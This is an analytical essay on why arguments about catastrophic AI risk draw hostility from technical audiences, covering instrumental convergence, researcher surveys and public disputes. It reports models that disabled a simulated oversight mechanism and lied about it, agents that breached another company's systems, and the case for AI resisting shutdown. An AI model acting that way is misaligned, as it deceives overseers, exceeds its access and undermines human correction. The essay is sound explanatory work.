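# Why arguments about catastrophic AI risk provoke backlash among technical audiences

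## What are the arguments, and what counts as backlash against them?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes deaths or loss of human control on a vast scale. Existential risk is the part of it that would end humanity or permanently disempower it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry, which is about as old as computing. In May 2023 many well-known AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some people who build AI agree with the signatories, others respond with counter-arguments, and some respond with ridicule, anger or accusations about hidden motives. Backlash is this last kind of hostile reaction, to a message or to its sender, and does not include calm disagreement, however firm.

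Researchers often summarize their view as a p(doom), an informal term for their estimated probability that AI leads to existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives a range from 99%, the estimate of computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, the estimate of Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks.

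### The argument from misaligned goals

The argument that most critics have in mind has four steps.

1. **AI may come to exceed human ability.** Companies have strong commercial reasons to build systems that plan and act without supervision, since such systems can replace human labor.
2. **Its goals may not match ours.** Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers mostly shape a modern system by rewarding behavior in training, and the reward can be a poor stand-in for what they want. Training can also teach the wrong lesson. In one experiment researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot and ignored it.
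3. **Many different goals give a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.** This is instrumental convergence.
4. **Correction may then fail.** Engineers normally find faults in use and repair them. A capable system with a reason to avoid repair also has a reason to hide the fault until nobody can stop it.

Step 3 is the least familiar, even to specialists. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea. Bostrom defines a convergent instrumental goal as one that raises an agent's chance of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even without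 fear of death or ill will, the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off if it is able to recognize that it would then fail at its errand.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes this precise by treating an agent with unknown goals as if its preferences were drawn at random. As a toy example, suppose a machine can end up in outcome A, B or C, and each is equally likely to be its favorite. Shutdown leads to A, while staying on leaves a choice between B and C. For two of the three possible favorites, the machine does better by staying on. If a running machine could reach 99 outcomes and a stopped one only one, staying on would be better for 99 of the 100 possible favorites.

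The obvious objection is that developers train AI systems for the goals they want, so those goals aren't random. Tarsney grants that the argument for catastrophe also requires that developers cannot be confident, before release, that they have trained out the tendency to seek power, and that a superhuman agent that values power would endanger humanity. He also proves that no measure of power can rank every set of options an agent might face, so in many situations instrumental convergence predicts nothing. It predicts more in the case that matters most, when an agent has a real chance at near-absolute power.

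Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is the most common reference for the full argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates it as six premises about the period up to 2070:

- Building powerful AI agents becomes possible and affordable.
- People have strong incentives to build them.
- Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
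- Some misaligned agents seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
- The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power.
- That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each of his six premises conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. A reader who gives every premise 80% ends at about 26%, and one who gives each 50% ends below 2%. Two people can therefore have calm, modest disagreements about each premise and still reach very different estimates.

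The evidence for the later steps has changed quickly. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) found the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong but the empirical evidence weak, with no convincing real-world example. By February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) could cite laboratory cases in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. They still judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

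That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A scientific panel of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly examined the incident. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had combined in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat uncertainty about one as evidence that these systems will stay controllable. The incident makes it much harder to argue that misaligned goals appear only in thought experiments, though skeptics can still rightly say that a contained breach is far from the disempowerment of humanity.

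### Misuse and gradual loss of control

Two other routes to catastrophe don't require a power-seeking AI. The simpler one is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI's skills to cause harm. The standard worry is biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Someone who finds instrumental convergence silly can consistently accept that misuse could lead to catastrophe.

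The other route is slow. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need human participation. Firms need workers, who spend their wages as consumers, and governments need taxpayers. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose out to firms that do not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. Economic power then brings influence over politics and culture, which makes the process harder to reverse. This could happen without any AI system betraying anyone, and aligning each system with its developer's wishes would not be enough to prevent it.

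Critics have also challenged gradual scenarios. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques two of them, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress while human influence declines.

"Loss of control" has no single meaning. Bengio and colleagues use it only when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The UN panel's definition is less strict, requiring only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. If a speaker intends the second meaning and an engineer hears the first, each will probably find the other unreasonable.

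### Four reactions that are easy to confuse

In two optional open questions, Field asked respondents to name the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk and to say what they found implausible in a short passage they had just read. The appendix quotes only a selection of the answers, so it illustrates some reactions but cannot show how common any of them is.

Reasoned disagreement means giving a reason to doubt a particular step in the argument. One respondent wrote that large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, "are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". If that is right, step 3 does not apply to them. The claim can be tested against evidence, and Tarsney partly answers it by pointing out that developers can embed a language model in a larger system that takes an objective, makes a plan and carries it out.

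Thorstad's own objection is a more developed example. He separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue power, and that they would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. He notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, while most defenses of instrumental convergence establish something closer to the first. The question is then whether training gives AI systems similar scruples. Thorstad thinks language models' grasp of moral reasons makes extreme misalignment unlikely. However, the UN panel found that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly violate safety instructions, which is a reason not to rely on that grasp.

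Indifference is harder to find in writing, because truly indifferent people leave the box blank or never open the email. The nearest thing in Field's appendix is the answer "The most pressing current risk is not 'evil AI destroying humanity'", whose writer named unethical corporations instead. That is a judgment about priorities, and the writer may have good reasons for it. Field wrote to 1,090 people, and about one in ten responded. Some of the silence may be avoidance rather than indifference, though the two look the same from the outside. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) classes avoidance as a way of protecting an existing view from an unwelcome message.

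Source derogation means dismissing a message by attacking the motives or competence of its sender. Fransen and colleagues distinguish it from contesting the content, and they cite earlier work that describes it as the low-effort option because the listener has to process only one cue, who is speaking. A respondent who objected to extrapolating from trends wrote, "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." The same answer also argued that extending Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, for long enough yields transistors smaller than physics allows. Much real hostility mixes insult and argument in this way, so a fair reader should set the insult aside and check whether a reason remains. Some questions about the sender are also legitimate, because when listeners have to take a claim on trust, the speaker's interests are relevant to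 how much trust to give.

The backfire effect is a shift in belief away from the position a message argues for. No answer in Field's appendix demonstrates it, and no single answer could. The closest in tone comes from a respondent who complained that the United States was "following the incredibly stupid behavior of Europe" by restricting AI development. Reading the passage may have made that person more opposed to regulation, or they may have held that view for years.

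Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, explain formally why backlash is hard to observe in an individual. The effect of a message on person *i* is *Y*ᵢ(message) − *Y*ᵢ(control), the attitude the person would express after seeing the message minus the attitude they would express without it. Each person either sees the message or doesn't, so nobody can observe the difference for an individual. Researchers can instead randomly assign many people to see the message or not and compare the average attitudes. If the message moves a group's average away from its position, at least some members moved away from it. If the average moves toward its position, a few members may still have moved away without being detected.

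Guess and Coppock use "backlash" more narrowly, to mean this effect rather than the hostile reaction described above. An engineer may respond angrily but still become slightly more convinced by the warning, or respond politely and become more skeptical.

### Who the technical audience is, and why its reaction matters

The technical audience consists of people who research or build AI and other software in universities or companies. It includes some of the most prominent people giving the warnings, such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, so the dispute is not simply between researchers and alarmists. The audience is also broad. Field invited people with at least a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning role or one accepted paper, and two thirds of those who answered were academics. An "AI expert" by these criteria may know a lot about training models without knowing anything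 about the literature on catastrophic risk.

Researchers review one another's papers and grant applications, so they will tend to underfund a topic they find embarrassing. Alignment work also needs people who can train large models and examine how they work, and those people consider what their colleagues will think. Jeff Clune, an AI researcher, recalled that "it was almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried".

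Governments rely on technical advice. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated experts to advise on the report by Bengio and colleagues. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed. Officials who hear opposite answers from equally qualified people have little basis for a decision. Field notes that undue alarm could lead to missed opportunities and that misplaced skepticism could prove catastrophic.

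### What psychology cannot settle

Psychologists have several accounts of why people resist unwelcome messages, but these don't show whether the messages are true. In *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, attributes disbelief to denial, cognitive dissonance and the difficulty of admitting that one's own work is dangerous. Some of this is plausible. Bengio has said that ego probably kept him from thinking about the danger earlier. But PauseAI's diagnosis depends on its claim that "the correct explanation is that AI is in fact dangerous". Without that claim, the same disbelief could be a sensible response to a weak argument.

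Judging a claim by where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. C. S. Lewis used the name Bulverism for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so silly. An engineer who rejects instrumental convergence could be right or wrong, whether the rejection comes from wounded pride or a month of careful reading. A psychological explanation can, however, change how much weight testimony deserves. If outsiders treat researchers' skepticism as evidence because researchers know the technology, they have reason to rely on it less when they learn that some of it comes from pride or peer pressure, but this gives them no reason to think that any of the four steps is true.

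Psychological explanations can be applied to believers as well as skeptics. PauseAI says most people start from ridicule or disbelief and become afraid only after long thought, and it presents this as the truth sinking in. A skeptic could describe the same process as immersion in a worried community. The page's writer also reports stress, anxiety and a strong pressure to act, which a critic could use to argue that alarm is motivated, as easily as PauseAI argues that denial is. Neither explanation helps settle whether a capable machine with the wrong goal would resist being switched off.

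## What do AI researchers say about catastrophic risk when they are surveyed?

The large surveys of AI researchers covered probabilities, worries and priorities, but not how respondents feel about people who warn of catastrophe. The answers give an idea of how many researchers take the risk seriously and how many simply rank it low. They don't show how many are hostile to the people giving the warnings.

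The research project AI Impacts runs the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports results from its 2023 round. At University College London (UCL), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) let researchers describe their main worry in their own words for *What are AI researchers worried about?* For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which they questioned a panel of specialists over three rounds. In February 2026, people attending a summit on existential security, most of them leaders in AI safety and related work, gave estimates of the risk.

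| Survey | When | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading AI venues, about one in seven of those invited | Probability that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers, about 4% of those invited | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
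| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | 272 experts on AI risk | Probability of catastrophic harm from each of 24 risks within five years | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | 59 people who agreed to publication | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

### Estimates of the probability

Grace and colleagues sent a survey to people who had published in the previous year at leading AI conferences or in one journal. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports about 20,000 invitations. Half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

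When Grace and colleagues asked the same people about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one. Someone who regards the whole subject as science fiction would be unlikely to answer this way. Respondents also broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority.

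Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents know AI research but may have no particular skill at forecasting. The 5% is therefore better evidence of how seriously researchers took the possibility than of how likely it is. Respondents also gave that figure long before AI agents breached Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists a 2024 round with results "coming soon", but the journal paper covers only the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

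The Delphi panel gave much higher numbers, partly because it answered a much broader question. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk on a five-point scale of harm over the five years to late 2030. After each round, the experts could read one another's ratings and reasons and revise their own. Assuming governments and companies add no new safeguards, the panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more for 18 of the risks. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design and the ability to spread itself.

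"Catastrophic" in this study means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005, so an expert could give a high answer without expecting anything close to human extinction. Even when the panel assumed that people take practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality with unemployment.

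Nobody should add these numbers up. If 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Either the risks overlap heavily, as Saeri and colleagues say some of them do, or the experts had the lower thresholds in mind. Saeri and colleagues also say that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

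The panel also differs from the other samples because its members already work on the subject. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes them as AI risk experts from industry, academia, government and the community. Their answers are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary machine-learning researcher thinks. This applies even more to the summit attendees, who had chosen to spend their time on existential risk. Their median of 25% is five times the AI Impacts median, but the gap can't show which group is better informed, because people with high estimates go into the field and working in it exposes people to more of the arguments.

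### Why 5% and 3% can both be true

O'Donovan and colleagues sent their survey to 99,516 randomly chosen researchers with AI papers on a preprint server. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analyzed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited, and 3,718 of these included an answer to the open question about the respondent's main worry. The team sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was well down the list at 3.4%.

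Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its own question with "Our survey suggests not". She did most of the sorting and read thousands of the replies, so her impression that researchers' concerns are varied and practical deserves some weight. But that answer goes further than the survey question can support.

A median estimate shows how likely researchers think extinction is, while the UCL share shows how many put it first among their concerns. If 100 researchers all estimate a 5% chance of extinction but worry more about malicious use, their median is 5% and the share who name extinction is zero. If three researchers think extinction is nearly certain and the other 97 think it is impossible, the median is zero and the share is 3%. These two groups would react very differently to a warning about catastrophe, but their UCL shares would be nearly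 the same.

A researcher can have ordinary reasons to rank a 5% risk of extinction below other concerns. Misinformation is already a problem, and researchers can often do something about it. Extinction is remote and hard to picture, and people's worry doesn't follow probability very closely.

Still, the two results are somewhat hard to reconcile. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, far more than most of the harms on UCL's list could plausibly cause. Anyone who took the 5% literally and ranked worries by expected deaths would have named extinction. Perhaps most researchers don't rank worries that way, or think the danger is too far off to trouble them now. Or perhaps many of them never seriously believed the 5% and entered it because the form required a number. If so, the AI Impacts median exaggerates how much researchers have accepted the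 argument, and neither survey rules this out.

The two teams also surveyed different groups. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six selective venues. UCL's sample included scientists from other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study them, some of whom would have had little reason to think about superintelligence.

The 3% figure for existential risk also depends on how UCL's team categorized the answers. The team counted worries about alignment and control separately (4.0%), as it did unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and the loss of human agency through automation (1.0%). If no answer fell into two of these categories, they and existential risk together make 10%, about the same as malicious use. Karanam says that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment. The malicious-use category may also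 contain people who were thinking of engineered pandemics, which would be catastrophic without any rogue AI. It does contain at least one person who had considered the rogue-AI scenario and rejected it: "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself".

### How wording and format move the numbers

To test the effect of wording, Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts gave random subsets of respondents different versions of some questions. Researchers asked about AI advances causing human extinction or disempowerment gave a median probability of 5%. Those asked about *human inability to control* advanced AI causing the same outcome gave a median of 10%. The second estimate should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. Psychologists have long known that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, even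 when the detail can only make it less likely. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

The answers about timing depended even more on how the question was asked. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point for all tasks 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. When the way a question is asked changes the answers by this amount, the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction doesn't mean much.

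IFLScience reported on an earlier survey of language-processing researchers, in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "on the level of all-out nuclear war". This was an agree-or-disagree question, so someone who puts the chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% could both agree. The 36% figure is therefore compatible with the AI Impacts median and with a much lower one.

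Some researchers object to the AI Impacts questions themselves. According to Scientific American, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because of how the survey framed the issue, and Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part and later regretted it. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and they note that an organization focused on existential risk runs the survey series. They are hardly neutral themselves, since they call existential risks speculative and present the 3% as a corrective to the priorities of AI safety researchers.

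The critics are probably right that asking for a probability overstates concern, since a respondent who thinks the idea is silly still has to enter a number, and 1% or 5% looks more modest than zero. UCL's format understates it, because respondents can't give a second worry. Asking respondents to rate several concerns side by side avoids both problems, and AI Impacts did this for a list of scenarios. Free to express as many concerns as they liked, more than half of respondents still thought that "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about misinformation, authoritarian control and worsening inequality, among others.

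### Company researchers and academics

The UCL results give limited support to the idea that company researchers play down catastrophe because their salaries depend on AI. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. None of the firm researchers named environmental harm as their main worry, compared with 2% of those in universities. But Karanam reports that about 3% named existential risk in both academia and industry. Firm researchers were more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), though neither worry reflects well on their employers.

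Researchers' main worries differed more by their beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI with the full range of human abilities, than by where they worked. About half of the respondents to the UCL survey agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype. Among those who did not, the figures were 1% and 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI, and the correlation cannot show which belief came first, but it fits the structure of Carlsmith's argument. Someone who rejects his first premise, that powerful AI agents will be possible, has no need to consider the rest and may well see the whole discussion as marketing.

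O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. AI has progressed very quickly since then, and some respondents may have changed their minds.

Interviews published in 2026 with 25 leading researchers show a clearer gap between companies and universities. The interviews covered whether AI that automates AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of systems builds a better one faster than the last. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies, which build the most advanced models. The academics knew the subject, since outside researchers needed published work on self-improving AI at a top venue to qualify. Company researchers work with unreleased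 models and may know more about how fast the technology is advancing. They also work among colleagues who expect rapid progress, and many own shares that will be worth more if it happens. Twenty-five interviews are too few to separate these explanations or to measure the gap across the field.

By the summer of 2026, some of the most vocal concern was coming from inside AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond human ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. The statement is not a survey, so it doesn't show what colleagues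 who did not sign believe. But with so many employees signing under their own names, it is hard to argue that only outsiders take loss of control seriously.

Researchers' views on pace may have shifted as well. Tech Brew (2025) reported from the UCL survey that about four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Together, these results are weak evidence of a large change, because rejecting "as quickly as possible" is a much milder position than wanting a slowdown. A majority for slowing also depends heavily on who answered and on what "slowing" would involve, since a voluntary pause, a law and a treaty with China would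 each attract different supporters.

### Where researchers differ from the public

O'Donovan and colleagues expected AI researchers to see things very differently from the public. They asked researchers questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, and the two groups largely agreed on harms. Both chose disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime as the three main negative effects. The public's next choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social interaction.

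Researchers and the public differed most over AI's benefits. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, compared with 57% of the public, while 9% of researchers and 28% of the public thought the risks greater. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, while 36% of the public did not expect one. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample was British, though O'Donovan and colleagues found UK-based researchers answered much like the rest.

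Researchers who like AI can still think it dangerous. O'Donovan and colleagues summarize a study by Luye Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, which grouped people by how much risk and how much benefit they perceived. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, roughly twice the share among the public, and only 0.2% were indifferent. A warning that AI could go badly wrong therefore matches what many of them already think. But listeners may take it to imply that the technology was a mistake, which contradicts what nearly all of them believe, even if the speaker didn't intend that.

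### How common is hostility?

The survey answers closest to hostility are complaints about hype and public misunderstanding, which 5.1% and 5.4% of UCL's respondents gave as their main worry. One objected that people treat AI "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Many others in these categories were complaining about companies that oversell their products, a different grievance that some safety researchers share. Another 1.4% said nothing about AI worried them.

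These figures don't set an upper limit on hostility, because a researcher may despise talk of extinction and still worry most about bias or jobs. The AI Impacts results do suggest a rough limit. If roughly four in ten researchers give at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, those researchers are unlikely to find the argument ridiculous, even if some of the people who make it irritate them. Most of the hostility to the argument should then come from the rest, many of whom give a low estimate and get on with their work. The most reasonable reading is that researchers normally treat the risk as a low priority and only a minority are hostile to the argument, though nobody has measured how large that minority is.

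Most of the people contacted for these surveys never answered, and this is a bigger problem than any of the wording effects. About 126 people in the UCL survey named existential risk as their main worry. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 0.1%, if nobody who skipped the question or ignored the email shared that worry, to 96%, if all of them did. Both extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer, usually that they resemble those who did.

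Grace and colleagues tested that assumption and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but they could compare only characteristics they could look up, which don't include attitudes. Dietterich's refusal was due to his attitude. If 20% of researchers were hostile to the subject and half as likely as the others to answer, they would make up only about 11% of respondents. The bias could also run the other way, since angry people sometimes welcome a chance to be heard. O'Donovan and colleagues, who offered no payment, assume some self-selection by people interested in questions like theirs. Field's much smaller survey, of 111 experts, has the same weakness.

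These surveys largely miss some of the technical audience. AI Impacts and UCL found their respondents through published papers, so they missed most software engineers, who rarely write any. UCL's questionnaire was available only in English, and 8% of those who named a country worked in China. Nearly all of the large-sample evidence also dates from 2023 and 2024, when researchers had seen chatbots but not yet agents that break into other companies' computers. Those who dismissed the idea then may have changed their minds since.

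## How did the quarrel among researchers develop?

Researchers express far more anger in public exchanges than in survey answers. Some of that anger comes from the field's history of failed predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any job that people do. Governments cut funding in the 1970s when results fell short, and in the late 1980s the market for expert systems, programs that follow hand-written rules, collapsed. Researchers call these slumps AI winters, and many learned from them to distrust anyone who talked about human-level machines.

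### Hype cycles and *Superintelligence*

In *Facing ai extinction*, the AI researcher David Krueger wrote that by 2012, after several hype cycles had come to nothing, most researchers no longer asked what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They worked on narrower problems such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the danger again, he wrote, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. Krueger takes the danger seriously and was reporting his own impressions after ten years in the field, so this is one side's account. But his claim that AI researchers often don't know the arguments themselves fits what Field found about instrumental convergence.

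The outsiders became much more visible in 2014, when Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Elon Musk recommended the book and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That December, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. A philosopher, an entrepreneur and a physicist were now the public face of the worry, and none did machine-learning research. Bostrom wrote in his preface that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close, but newspaper readers could easily miss that.

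In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars, a reply that people still quote. He thought killer robots might arrive in the far future, but he saw no path to them from the software he and his colleagues were writing. He wanted people to talk about automation and jobs instead.

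Ng's comparison of AI risk to overcrowding on Mars implied that human-level AI was very distant and that nobody could do useful work on its risks so early. The first claim was reasonable in 2015, when most researchers thought the same, but the second does not follow from it. Stuart Russell later answered with his own version of the comparison, in which AI companies were in effect planning to move everyone to Mars without asking what people would breathe there. Ng was one of the field's best-known teachers, so his joke gave young researchers who heard it a good reason not to choose the topic for a thesis.

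Milder wording got a much better reception. In January 2015, many leading AI researchers signed an open letter calling for more research on keeping AI robust and beneficial, without predicting any deaths.

### The two letters of 2023

By 2023 it was harder to say that the technology was far away. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio signed it.

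Yann LeCun and Ng argued against the pause in an online broadcast. They thought governments should regulate products rather than research, and that a pause would delay real benefits. LeCun joked on Twitter that the Catholic Church of 1440 had called for a six-month moratorium on the printing press. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had warned about AI for two decades, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted a worldwide halt to large training runs. Krueger recalled that the White House press secretary could not help laughing when a reporter asked her about the idea that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

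The angriest replies came from AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. The pause letter's first footnote cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four published a statement rejecting the letter. They argued that its signatories were worrying about imaginary digital minds while companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the internet with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose what data they used and to answer for the results.

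The quarrel also had a personal history. Gebru and Mitchell had both lost their jobs at Google, on bitter terms, after a dispute over the 2021 paper, which criticized the kind of product Google was developing. Two years later, they watched executives receive respectful press coverage for saying that the same kind of product might destroy the world.

In May 2023 those executives and hundreds of researchers, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. The journal Nature objected in an editorial that picturing AI as an all-powerful machine makes governments compete to own it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The editorial also objected that this picture allows a narrow group of executives and technologists to dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences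 of AI, told the journal that such letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

Neither objection depends on how likely extinction is. Someone could put the chance at 10% and still think the statement helped the wrong people. Calling extinction risk a distraction also implies that attention to it takes attention away from discrimination or labor, which could be true or false whatever the size of the risk. Many safety researchers took the complaint as a denial of the danger, and many ethics researchers saw the extinction statement as a denial of harms they had spent years documenting.

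### "Doomer" and "accelerationist"

"Doomer" was internet slang for people who had given up hope about oil supplies, the climate or life in general. In 2022 and 2023 people began using it for those who expected AI to end in disaster, nearly always as an insult.

In 2010 the critic Benjamin Noys used the term "accelerationist", disapprovingly, for theorists who wanted to speed capitalism up rather than resist it. In 2022 a group of mostly pseudonymous Twitter users took up the idea as "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, and argued that building AI as fast as possible was a moral good. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible by careful calculation and whose donors have funded much of the research on AI safety. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in a similar spirit, which listed both "existential risk" and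 "tech ethics" among its enemy ideas without distinguishing between the two camps. A month later, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive for a few days. Much of the press explained this as a fight between doomers and accelerationists, although the board's stated reason was that Altman had not been candid with it.

The labels fit people badly. "Doomer" covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop development, and company researchers who put the risk at 10% and still work on the next model. The other side includes both LeCun, who thinks the danger is imaginary, and people who think machines should replace us. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, signed the pause letter in 2023, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he listed it among the publicity successes of the "Doomers".

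Labels can also affect careers. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that he would probably hire Coxon to train models "if he wasn't a doomer". Coxon's resignation as a researcher at Anthropic started the largest of these quarrels.

### A bestseller, then a summer of incidents

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that if any company builds superintelligence with methods like today's, the superintelligence will kill everybody. The book sold very well. According to Marcus, the New York Times Book Review compared it to Scientology. He reviewed it more kindly in the Times Literary Supplement and still thinks it works as a call to take AI risk seriously, but he found the part on how AI would wipe out humanity unconvincing.

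The book's title alone put it far from the views of most researchers in the field. A researcher could worry much more about AI risk than the typical respondent to the AI Impacts survey and still find the book absurdly overconfident.

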